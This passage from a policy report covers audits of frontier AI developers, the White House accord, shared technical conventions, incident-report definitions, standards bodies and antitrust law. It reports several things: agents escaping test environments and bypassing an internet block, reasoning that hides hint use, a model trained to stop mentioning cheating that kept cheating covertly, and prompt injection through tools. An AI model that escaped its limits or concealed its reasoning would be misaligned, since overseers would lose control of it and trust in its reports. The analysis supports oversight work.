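Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. These were not the terms of an independent audit. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. The published criticism suggests Anthropic used its power with restraint, but a supervisor could not rely on every developer to do so, and outsiders might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

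Anthropic gave METR better terms for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on 5 November. METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. This seems a sensible minimum for outside audits, because it protects secrets while letting readers know when a conclusion depends on something they can't see.

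With this access, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. However, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous risk report. A company that writes the threshold, revises it and decides when a model has crossed it has a lot of room for both honest error and self-interest. A substantive standard would at least stop developers from writing and revising their own thresholds.

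### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common American commitment on audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which takes part in CAISI's voluntary testing, did not sign.

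Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
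3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The clause on hacking followed a series of disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models in test environments reached outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

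The second layer resembles internal audit, which many large companies already have. Internal auditors work for the company but check its risk management independently of the managers who run it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors could give boards and regulators more confidence in a company's controls as a whole, and complement outside evaluations, if the function is designed to suit frontier AI. Internal auditors can see far more than a visiting auditor, but their findings will have little effect unless the board is willing to act on them against the chief executive's wishes. This is especially difficult at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so decides who sits on the board.

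The external auditor's task in the third layer falls between the two kinds of audit. The auditor checks whether controls work, which is more demanding than checking whether a company followed its own procedure. But the accord does not define how safe a model must be, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same controls. METR's October review shows what an outside assessor can find without such a standard, and how much a company can restrict the assessor.

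The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A signatory that skipped its external audit would break a public promise, but the accord gives no official the power to penalise it. Customers, investors and journalists could still apply some pressure if they found out.

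Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text is compatible with both views, since it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The signatories also promised to work out shared safety standards at regular meetings, according to Mascellino. They could start with small questions, such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task and whether it may use a debugger.

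## Shared conventions in the technology itself

Besides test conditions, rival developers could share conventions for how their models exchange messages with other software, how their products label generated images, and how their engineers record training runs and accidents. If every developer followed the same conventions, a supervisor could compare companies without first converting their records to a common format.

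Yoo (2026) describes such standards as infrastructure in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*. Several companies usually contribute to one AI system, including those that supply data, train the model, fine-tune it and sell the product. Standards clarify which company handles which task and how the parts fit together. The conventions that companies need to work together are already widely used, but most of those that would mainly inform a supervisor are still drafts or ideas.

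| Convention | What it fixes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Messages between AI applications and outside tools | In wide use |
| C2PA metadata | A signed record of where a file came from | Published standard, in use but far from universal |
| SynthID watermark | A hidden signal in generated content | In use in Google's products |
| Readable reasoning | Intermediate work in ordinary language | Common practice, but no written standard |
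| Training-run declaration | The facts a developer records about a run | Partial forms exist, but no common machine-readable format |
| Incident report | What counts as an incident and what to record | Voluntary federal definitions, but no common format |

### Connecting models to tools

A language model produces only text, so it needs another program to act on that text to look up an order or change a file. Without a common protocol, five AI products and 20 tools could need 100 separate connections, one for each pair. A common protocol reduces this to 25 adapters, one for each product and each tool.

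Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions and the inputs each one needs. The AI application passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the application sends it to the server in the protocol's format. The server carries out the action and returns the result, which the application passes to the model.

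By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Its software kits had over 97 million downloads a month, though this overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

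That month Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. Eight large companies, including Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 to secure "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", as The Stack reported. The Agentic AI Foundation later announced 97 more members.

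The foundation is neutral between the big companies but not independent of them. Its neutrality is probably enough to stop Anthropic from changing the protocol to suit its own products. The paying members have less direct control over the protocol than the fee suggests, because MCP's existing maintainers still run the project.

The main benefit of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for a supervisor is that one program could read every developer's records of tool use. A rule could also refer to MCP, for instance by requiring a person to approve any MCP request to a laboratory robot. But using MCP doesn't oblige a company to keep its records or show them to anyone.

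The protocol also transmits harmful requests as reliably as harmless ones. A malicious server might list an action as "search files" and secretly copy the files elsewhere. A web page that a tool retrieves might contain hidden instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. And an agent that can run ordinary commands may not need MCP. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for storing software packages, a route that a list of approved tools could easily have missed.

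In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative includes research on agent identity, so that an online service could establish which agent is contacting it and who authorised that agent. MCP's November 2025 version added a way to identify servers, but someone investigating a break-in would more often need to identify the agent. The initiative produces voluntary guidelines and leaves industry to lead on the standards.

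### Marks of origin

Developers can mark generated content in two main ways. One is C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a format for metadata, which is information stored alongside an image or video. The program that makes the file records what it did and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. It then signs the record with a secret key. If someone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and checking software can warn the viewer.

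SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts a watermark in the content itself. In an image, it makes small changes to the pixels that a detector can find but people can't see. In text, it slightly shifts the model's choice between likely words, and the detector looks for the resulting pattern across a passage.

C2PA metadata and watermarks complement each other. The metadata can include a detailed history, but a screenshot doesn't include it. A watermark often survives a screenshot, but it contains much less information, and heavy editing or paraphrasing can destroy it. AI developers can't make C2PA work by themselves, because camera makers, editing programs and websites also have to preserve the metadata.

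A missing mark does little to prove that an image is not AI-generated. If half of 1,000 images are AI-generated and 80% of those still have a detectable mark, then 100 of the 600 unmarked images, or one in six, are AI-generated. People who run an open-weight model themselves can often switch off its watermarking, so the images most likely to deceive may be the least likely to have a mark.

Google wants Congress to require both kinds of mark for generative AI services, and Hassabis wants his standards body to check that models watermark their images. The EU's AI Act already includes a duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content, but it doesn't prescribe either technology. These marks could help a supervisor trace a fake video to the service that made it, but they provide almost no information about a training run or a model's ability to attack a network. Google's paper puts them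 under widely deployed AI rather than under the work of its proposed frontier regulator, and that seems right.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hassabis lists "human-readable output tokens to understand model reasoning" among the practices his standards body would check. The convention would require developers to keep these steps in ordinary language from training onwards. Nobody has written a standard for how readable the text must be or how to test it.

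Readable reasoning can reveal things that a record of actions cannot. When AISI's researchers replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software project, they could read the invalid arguments the model used to conclude that the people involved were simulated, which they could not have learned from its actions alone.

But a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model learned not to mention cheating but often still cheated.

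OpenAI's result affects how a standard should be worded. A rule that a model's reasoning must contain nothing alarming would encourage developers to train the alarming text away, leaving the supervisor worse off than with no rule. A better rule would require developers to disclose any training that rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning.

Keeping reasoning readable may also make a model slightly worse. While training R1, DeepSeek found that the model mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to follow but reduced performance a little. The loss in performance could become much larger if developers found that models reason better by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. A developer that kept to the convention would then have a weaker model than competitors that abandoned it.

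Access is another difficulty. Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. A supervisor would need the full text, since a summary could omit a crucial sentence.

### A declaration for a training run

Developers already record most of the important facts about a training run, but each uses its own format. Some partial conventions exist. SPDX, a standard way of listing software components, has included fields for AI models and datasets since 2024. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes with a documentation form that covers training compute, among other things. Neither is designed to let a supervisor follow a run in progress.

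A common declaration could be quite short. This one describes an invented model called Heron-3:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Heron-3, version 3.0, with a hash of the final parameter file |
| Run dates | 3 August to 1 November 2026 |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs |
| Counting method | 6 × active parameters (10^12) × tokens (2 × 10^13), with the European Commission's exclusions |
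| Hardware | 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second |
| Data cut-off | 31 March 2026 |
| Checkpoints tested | At 3 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs, for cyber and biological capabilities |
| Responsible officer | Head of model safety, with name and contact details |

A regulator could see at once that the run exceeds both common compute thresholds. It could also check the arithmetic and confirm that the parameters and tokens give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs and that the hardware figures imply a utilisation of 31%, well within the usual range. This would catch a careless mistake, but a dishonest developer could invent consistent figures.

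According to the list of checkpoints, the developer tested the model halfway through the run and then not again until the end, so about 45 days passed without a test if the run went at a steady pace. A regulator might ask for another test at 9 × 10^25 FLOPs next time.

The data cut-off helps readers interpret the results. If a set of test questions was public before 31 March, Heron-3's training data may include it, and a high score would mean less. The data may also include questions published after that date, because developers often add newer data during fine-tuning.

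The hash allows an outside tester to state exactly which model it tested. If the developer changes even one parameter, the hash changes too. A regulator could therefore tell that the tested file and a later one differ, but not whether the difference matters. The regulator also could not tell which file the developer was using to serve customers unless someone checked the developer's servers.

The declaration doesn't include the test results, so a regulator could not infer from it that Heron-3 is safe, or even what it can do. The data cut-off doesn't show whether the training data included virus sequences. If a much larger teacher model had supplied some of the training text, the compute entry would leave out the compute used to train the teacher, because the Commission excludes it. An honest declaration for one run is also no evidence that the developer hasn't carried out another in secret.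 A regulator would need other evidence, such as tamper-resistant records from the chips, to confirm the figures independently.

Even honest developers could fill in the same field differently. One might list a checkpoint as "tested" after a ten-minute automated check, and another only after two weeks of work by biologists. The common format would make such records look more comparable than they are. To prevent this, the testing field would have to name a specific test protocol, and the compute field a specific version of the counting rules. With those details, a supervisor could sort many declarations automatically.

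### Reporting incidents

The most developed federal work concerns accidents. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These range from limiting an agent's network access to notifying the government. Because of the president's September order, the document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents used "AI".

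The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. Applied to some of this year's events and one invented case, the definition works out roughly as follows:

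| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Nobody instructed them to leave the test environment |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacts a public chatbot | Yes | It got round the block on internet access, even without any known harm |
| Amazon's researchers jailbreak Fable 5 | No | People instructed the model |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send out private files (invented) | No | The definition treats an attacker's instructions as instructions |

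The definition separates a model that exceeds its limits unprompted from one that an attacker has hijacked, and the two need different remedies. But a supervisor that collected only control incidents would miss jailbreaks and prompt injection, so a common report would need categories for those as well.

It would also need a common severity scale. The guidance tells each organisation to set its own scoring and leaves common scores to future work, so one company's most serious category could be another's middle one. Much the same lack of a common scale made the Fable 5 dispute hard to settle in June.

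Times are easier to standardise, and they can show where a response was slow. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the agent within minutes, but the company took hours to stop the job. If the incident report had separate fields for the times of detection, investigation and shutdown, a supervisor could see that detection worked and that most of the delay came afterwards. If a company reported only that it had "contained the incident within three hours", the supervisor could not tell which part to improve.

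Raw incident counts would be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 incidents a year, but the first detects 80% of them and the second 20%. The first would report 40 and the second 10, so the laboratory with worse monitoring would look four times safer. Each report should therefore include how much agent activity the laboratory monitors and how well the monitoring performs in tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, raised other problems in slides for a workshop in May, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety information between companies and others, and warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. An engineer might hesitate to warn a rival company about a new jailbreak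 if the warning could start a 72-hour legal deadline. The Forum, whose members would benefit from looser deadlines, also objects to ones too short for thorough analysis. A short first report followed by a fuller one would meet most of this objection.

A common format would save some duplication, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting similar events. Cybersecurity offers a precedent, though a slow one. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks, but the rule that would put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. In the meantime, CISA expanded its existing form, adding details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A similar catalogue of the ways agents escape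 their limits would make AI reports much easier to compare, and it could be written before there is a legal duty to report.

Officials have a mandate to do more. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for bringing AI into existing incident-response practice. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has made a start with *AI Incident Response* (2026), which follows NIST's guidelines for cyber incidents. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating those guidelines as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A full account of the July break-in, for example, needed reports from both OpenAI, which knew what its agents had done, and Hugging Face, which knew what had happened to its systems.

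### The formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published a joint standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how an organisation manages AI. Companies can be certified as following it. Certification shows that a company has a process for identifying risks and assigning responsibility, but the standard doesn't specify how to count FLOPs, describe a checkpoint or score an escape.

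The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. Yoo notes that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready. Developers of the largest general-purpose models can use the voluntary code of practice while they wait for formal standards.

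In the United States, CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's new name. The unit also evaluates American and rival countries' systems, coordinates with other federal agencies and represents US interests abroad, including in work on international standards. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft general framework for managing AI risks, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework.

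Yoo favours flexible processes with many participants, and expects standards to vary between industries. Such variation suits the uses of AI, because a hospital and a bank need different things from a model, but it is less suited to records of the largest training runs. A handful of developers carry out these runs and do very similar work, so a supervisor gains most if their records all use the same fields.

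Open processes also take time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide to measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Company thresholds for biological weapons depend on this question. NIST published the draft on 24 November and will accept comments until 22 February 2027. That 90-day period is about as long as the interval at which Hassabis wants to replace outdated tests.

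## Whether rival developers can agree on common standards

Rival developers already share a protocol for connecting models to tools, because every company gains when its products work with other people's software. The leading laboratories say they also want common rules for testing, monitoring and reporting, but these are harder to agree on because they bring little direct profit and can reveal how a company builds its models.

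### The case for agreement

Only a few companies would have to agree, and their positions overlap. According to Axios, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want outside testing, a single body to set standards and certify compliance, and US leadership. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on using third-party tests to develop standards.

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagree about who should hold the power. Amodei would give it to a federal agency and Hassabis to an industry-funded body. Altman proposed an international forum that "establishes accepted standards" and shares AI with the countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). These differences mostly concern enforcement, so the companies could still agree on how to run a test.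 Nguyen and colleagues write that the form of the institution "was never the hard part".

Each company would also benefit from predictable rules, as the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that a clear review process would stop safety evaluations from becoming "an unpredictable bottleneck".

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had committed the company six days earlier to building voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support", in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane wants to begin with monitoring models for misaligned behaviour. The three companies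 had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes it as modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator, and notes that the laboratories first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027. Without federal oversight, the body would lack an essential part of the FINRA model, because a laboratory that disliked a rule could leave.

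OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also helped to found the Appia Foundation in June. The Linux Foundation, which hosts it, says Appia will turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The testing company Nemko Digital lists 13 founding members, not including Anthropic. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others announced another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Companies are willing to join standards groups, but with this many groups they could end up with several competing standards.

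### Reasons for doubt

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supports common standards but said on a July podcast that "we don't have consensus on what the standard should be" (Frazier and Walker, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). Google's plan to begin with procedural audits also rests on the assumption that there is no such consensus.

Walker also worries about speed, because models advance every few months but a rule written into law can last for years. A convention for counting compute written in early 2024 might reasonably have covered only pretraining. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, the convention would soon have missed the growing share of compute used after pretraining.

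His remedy is to regulate "outputs, not inputs", so that standards set the goal and engineers choose the method. That would reduce the risk of forcing everyone to use a poor technique, but it fits badly with OpenAI's position. Lehane would require developers to monitor models during development, and wants shared rules on when development should slow or stop. Such rules govern how a company works, whatever the finished model does. Google and OpenAI could therefore found a standards body together but disagree about its first standard.

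Trade secrets are another obstacle. A supervisor can promise to keep the record of a training run confidential, but the engineers who draft the standard in an industry body may work for a competitor.

The companies that write the rules may also favour themselves. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports critics' claim that the laboratories' safety campaign is partly meant to entrench them against smaller rivals. Lehane, too, warns against "entrenching incumbents", and wants the duties to fall on a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's plan helps to define which harms deserve a special regulator. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls Hassabis's proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving"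 but would accept it if governments made the standards binding.

Companies in other industries have used standard-setting to block rival products. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel conduit, who argued that plastic was unsafe, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to what the steel companies had done.

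### Two firms and one convention

The companies' incentives depend on what they must give up to adopt a convention. Suppose two companies are considering a common format for incident reports, and each would give up 1 unit of value to adopt it. If both adopt it, each gains 3 units, because they can learn from each other's accidents and share an outside reviewer. If only one adopts it, neither gains anything.

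Each firm gains 3 − 1 = 2 if both adopt the standard and 0 if neither does. Both outcomes are stable, because a firm would lose 2 by abandoning a standard its rival uses and 1 by adopting one its rival doesn't use. A firm should adopt the standard if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. A credible public promise could therefore be enough to get both firms to adopt, without any penalty.

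Agreement is easier when there are few developers. Suppose a firm gives up 1 unit of value by adopting a standard and gets back 3 only if every firm adopts it, and that each of the others is independently 90% likely to do so. With five firms, the chance that the other four all adopt is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the expected value of adopting is 3 × 0.66 − 1, or about 1. With twelve firms, the chance falls to 31%, and adopting brings a small expected loss. Real standards usually bring some benefit when only some firms adopt them, so the number of firms would matter less than in this example.

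If the reports also expose secrets worth 4 to the firm that files them, each firm ends up with 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 even when both adopt the format. Each does better by staying out whatever the other does, so neither adopts without a mandate. A penalty above 2 would persuade a firm that was sure its rival would comply, but the penalty would have to exceed 5 to persuade a firm that expected to comply alone.

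| Situation | Both adopt | One adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrets exposed | 2 each | −1 for the adopter, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| Secrets worth 4 exposed, no gain to the rival | −2 each | −5 for the adopter, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| Secrets worth 4 exposed, rival gains 4 | 2 each | −5 for the adopter, 4 for the other | 0 each |

The firms' reasons to welcome a mandate depend on who benefits from the disclosed secrets. If nobody in the industry gains from them, a mandate leaves both firms worse off, and only a benefit to the public can justify it. If each firm gains what the other loses, both would be better off under a mandate, but neither will adopt the format voluntarily, so a company could sincerely ask for regulation and still refuse to adopt the format first.

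Better confidentiality can sometimes replace a mandate. If a neutral body removed the sensitive details and cut the exposure from 4 to 1, adoption by both firms would again be stable, and each would gain 1. Companies should therefore find it easiest to agree to share facts that reveal little, such as how many attempts a test allows or when monitoring detected an incident. The law will probably have to require them to report training efficiency and data sources to a supervisor in confidence.

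### What fifty standards experts said

Rival developers might settle common standards through international bodies such as ISO and IEC. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts to find out how well suited these bodies are to advanced AI. The experts were people who write formal standards, people in competing industry groups, and people in government and companies who use standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose them for variety, so the study shows the range of informed opinion but not how common each view is.

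Their case study was harmful bias in large language models. Engineers know several ways to measure and reduce bias in a program that only sorts job applicants, because an auditor can compare how often it selects applicants from each group. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so no single selection rate can describe its bias. Many existing standards are for simpler systems like the sorting program.

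Fairness also depends on values and local law. Under a rule of thumb used in the United States, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 men, shortlisting fewer than 40 of 100 women would raise concern. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a system built to a standard that followed this rule.

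The interviewees praised the formal bodies' reputation and careful procedures, but described several practical problems:

- An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and faster procedures involve less scrutiny.
- One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process.
- Some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote.
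- Most companies have little reason to adopt the finished standards unless a law or a customer demands them.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies are poorly placed to write detailed technical specifications. They propose that these bodies standardise well-established practices, such as how an organisation manages risk, and work on the details with faster groups, including industry consortia and government AI institutes. Appia appears to have been designed for much the same role.

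The study's interviewees said that OpenAI was largely absent from formal standards work, but this may be out of date. The company now takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, though it doesn't say how many people it sends or what they have contributed.

### From bias to severe risks

Roberts and Ziosi do not present bias as representative of every AI problem, and some parts of their argument apply to severe risks better than others. Their finding about speed applies directly, because a test of hacking skill can become too easy within months, long before a formal committee could approve a replacement.

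Disagreement over values should be less of a problem, because nearly every government wants to prevent biological attacks. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Walker asks whether models should be 99.9% or 99.99% reliable, and calls this a democratic choice. Out of a million dangerous requests, a model that blocked 99.9% would let through 1,000, and one that blocked 99.99% would let through 100. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special authority to decide whether the extra protection is worth the trade-offs.

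Wide participation is harder to justify for standards on severe risks. An open process has clear advantages for standards on bias, because people whom a biased system might harm can contribute knowledge that engineers lack. But the joint ISO and IEC committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and it could not safely discuss the details of a test for virus-making skill with all of them. Formal bodies are therefore probably even less suited to detailed specifications for severe risks, though they could still standardise how a company assigns responsibility or responds to an incident.

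*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends a similar division. A small group of like-minded countries would work on safety thresholds, because they can move quickly and have the expertise. A US–China process could handle incident response plans, and a globally inclusive one would suit technical interfaces. The small group would have the least legitimacy with other countries, a serious drawback if it wanted them to follow its thresholds.

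### Standards that spread and standards that stalled

In the 1980s ISO developed the OSI networking standards through a formal process with governments' support, while a looser community of engineers developed TCP/IP, the protocols the internet uses today. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy OSI-compatible equipment. TCP/IP won anyway, because it already worked on more equipment and people could use it to reach a growing network. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

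MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, spread in a similar way and came into wide use in less time than ISO takes to write even its quickest standards. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that internet protocols helped companies' products work together, while most AI safety standards protect other people from harm. Companies have much weaker reasons to develop and adopt safety standards of this kind without outside pressure.

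Even useful internet standards have stalled when early adopters gained little. Engineers published IPv6 in the 1990s to replace the internet's shrinking supply of addresses, but about three decades later, roughly half of Google's users connect with it. BGPsec, a 2017 standard that lets networks verify the route that data takes, has hardly spread. It gives full protection only if every network along the route uses it, so the first network to deploy it gets almost no benefit. A safety convention among AI developers could easily fail for the same reason.

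Encrypted web browsing is a more encouraging precedent. For years many website owners didn't bother with encryption because their sites worked without it. Then free certificates cut the cost, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling all unencrypted pages "not secure". One company could put pressure on millions of site owners because it controlled how visitors saw their pages.

The equivalent for AI might be a large cloud provider or a government buyer that refused models that lacked a common test record. Private customers are less likely to do this, because so many industries use these models that no single buyer has much influence over the developers.

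### Europe's missing standards

When a law depends on technical standards, delays in writing them can hold up the law, as the EU is finding with its AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission then proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

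The bodies could adopt some ISO and IEC standards directly, but Roberts and Ziosi report that others were inadequate for the Act. A standard for managing a company's risks, for example, may not cover the risks to a job applicant's rights. The drafters also had to reach consensus on standards for a law that was still being negotiated when the Commission requested them.

The voluntary code of practice spared the largest general-purpose models most of this delay, and a similar approach would be sensible for frontier AI generally. A legislator can set the duty, let developers follow an interim code, and adopt formal standards once people have tried the methods. If the duty has to wait for the standard, a company that wants to postpone the rule has a reason to slow the committee writing it. Revision can also be slow, since committees typically revise ISO standards every five years, though they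 can start earlier.

### The competition-law problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Companies can usually agree on a common reporting format with little legal risk. An agreement to hold back new models is far riskier because it looks like an agreement to limit supply.

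Safety can be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule by the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't cooperate more. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns, the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The government added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.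 Companies can ask officials to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months.

The authors helped to develop the exemption they recommend, and they admit that personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. But developers do face a legal risk. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because public support for a slowdown is not in itself one.

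Others think existing antitrust law leaves enough room for joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller sees several ways to do it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law.

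A 2004 law supports that suggestion. It limits the damages a standards body can owe, provided that the body notifies the government of its work and follows an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority would have a stronger claim to this protection if smaller developers had a real say.

### The proposed exemption

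U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The bill, which is not law, would let companies share information and assistance to reduce six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

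A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement if the company failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

| Agreement between rivals | Risk under current law | Under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
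| A common way to count compute | Low | Probably not covered, and hardly needs to be |
| A shared test of hacking skill | Fairly low | Probably covered |
| A joint 60-day delay before releasing new models | High | Covered after notice, if the purpose is right |
| Minimum prices to pay for safety work | Illegal | Not covered |

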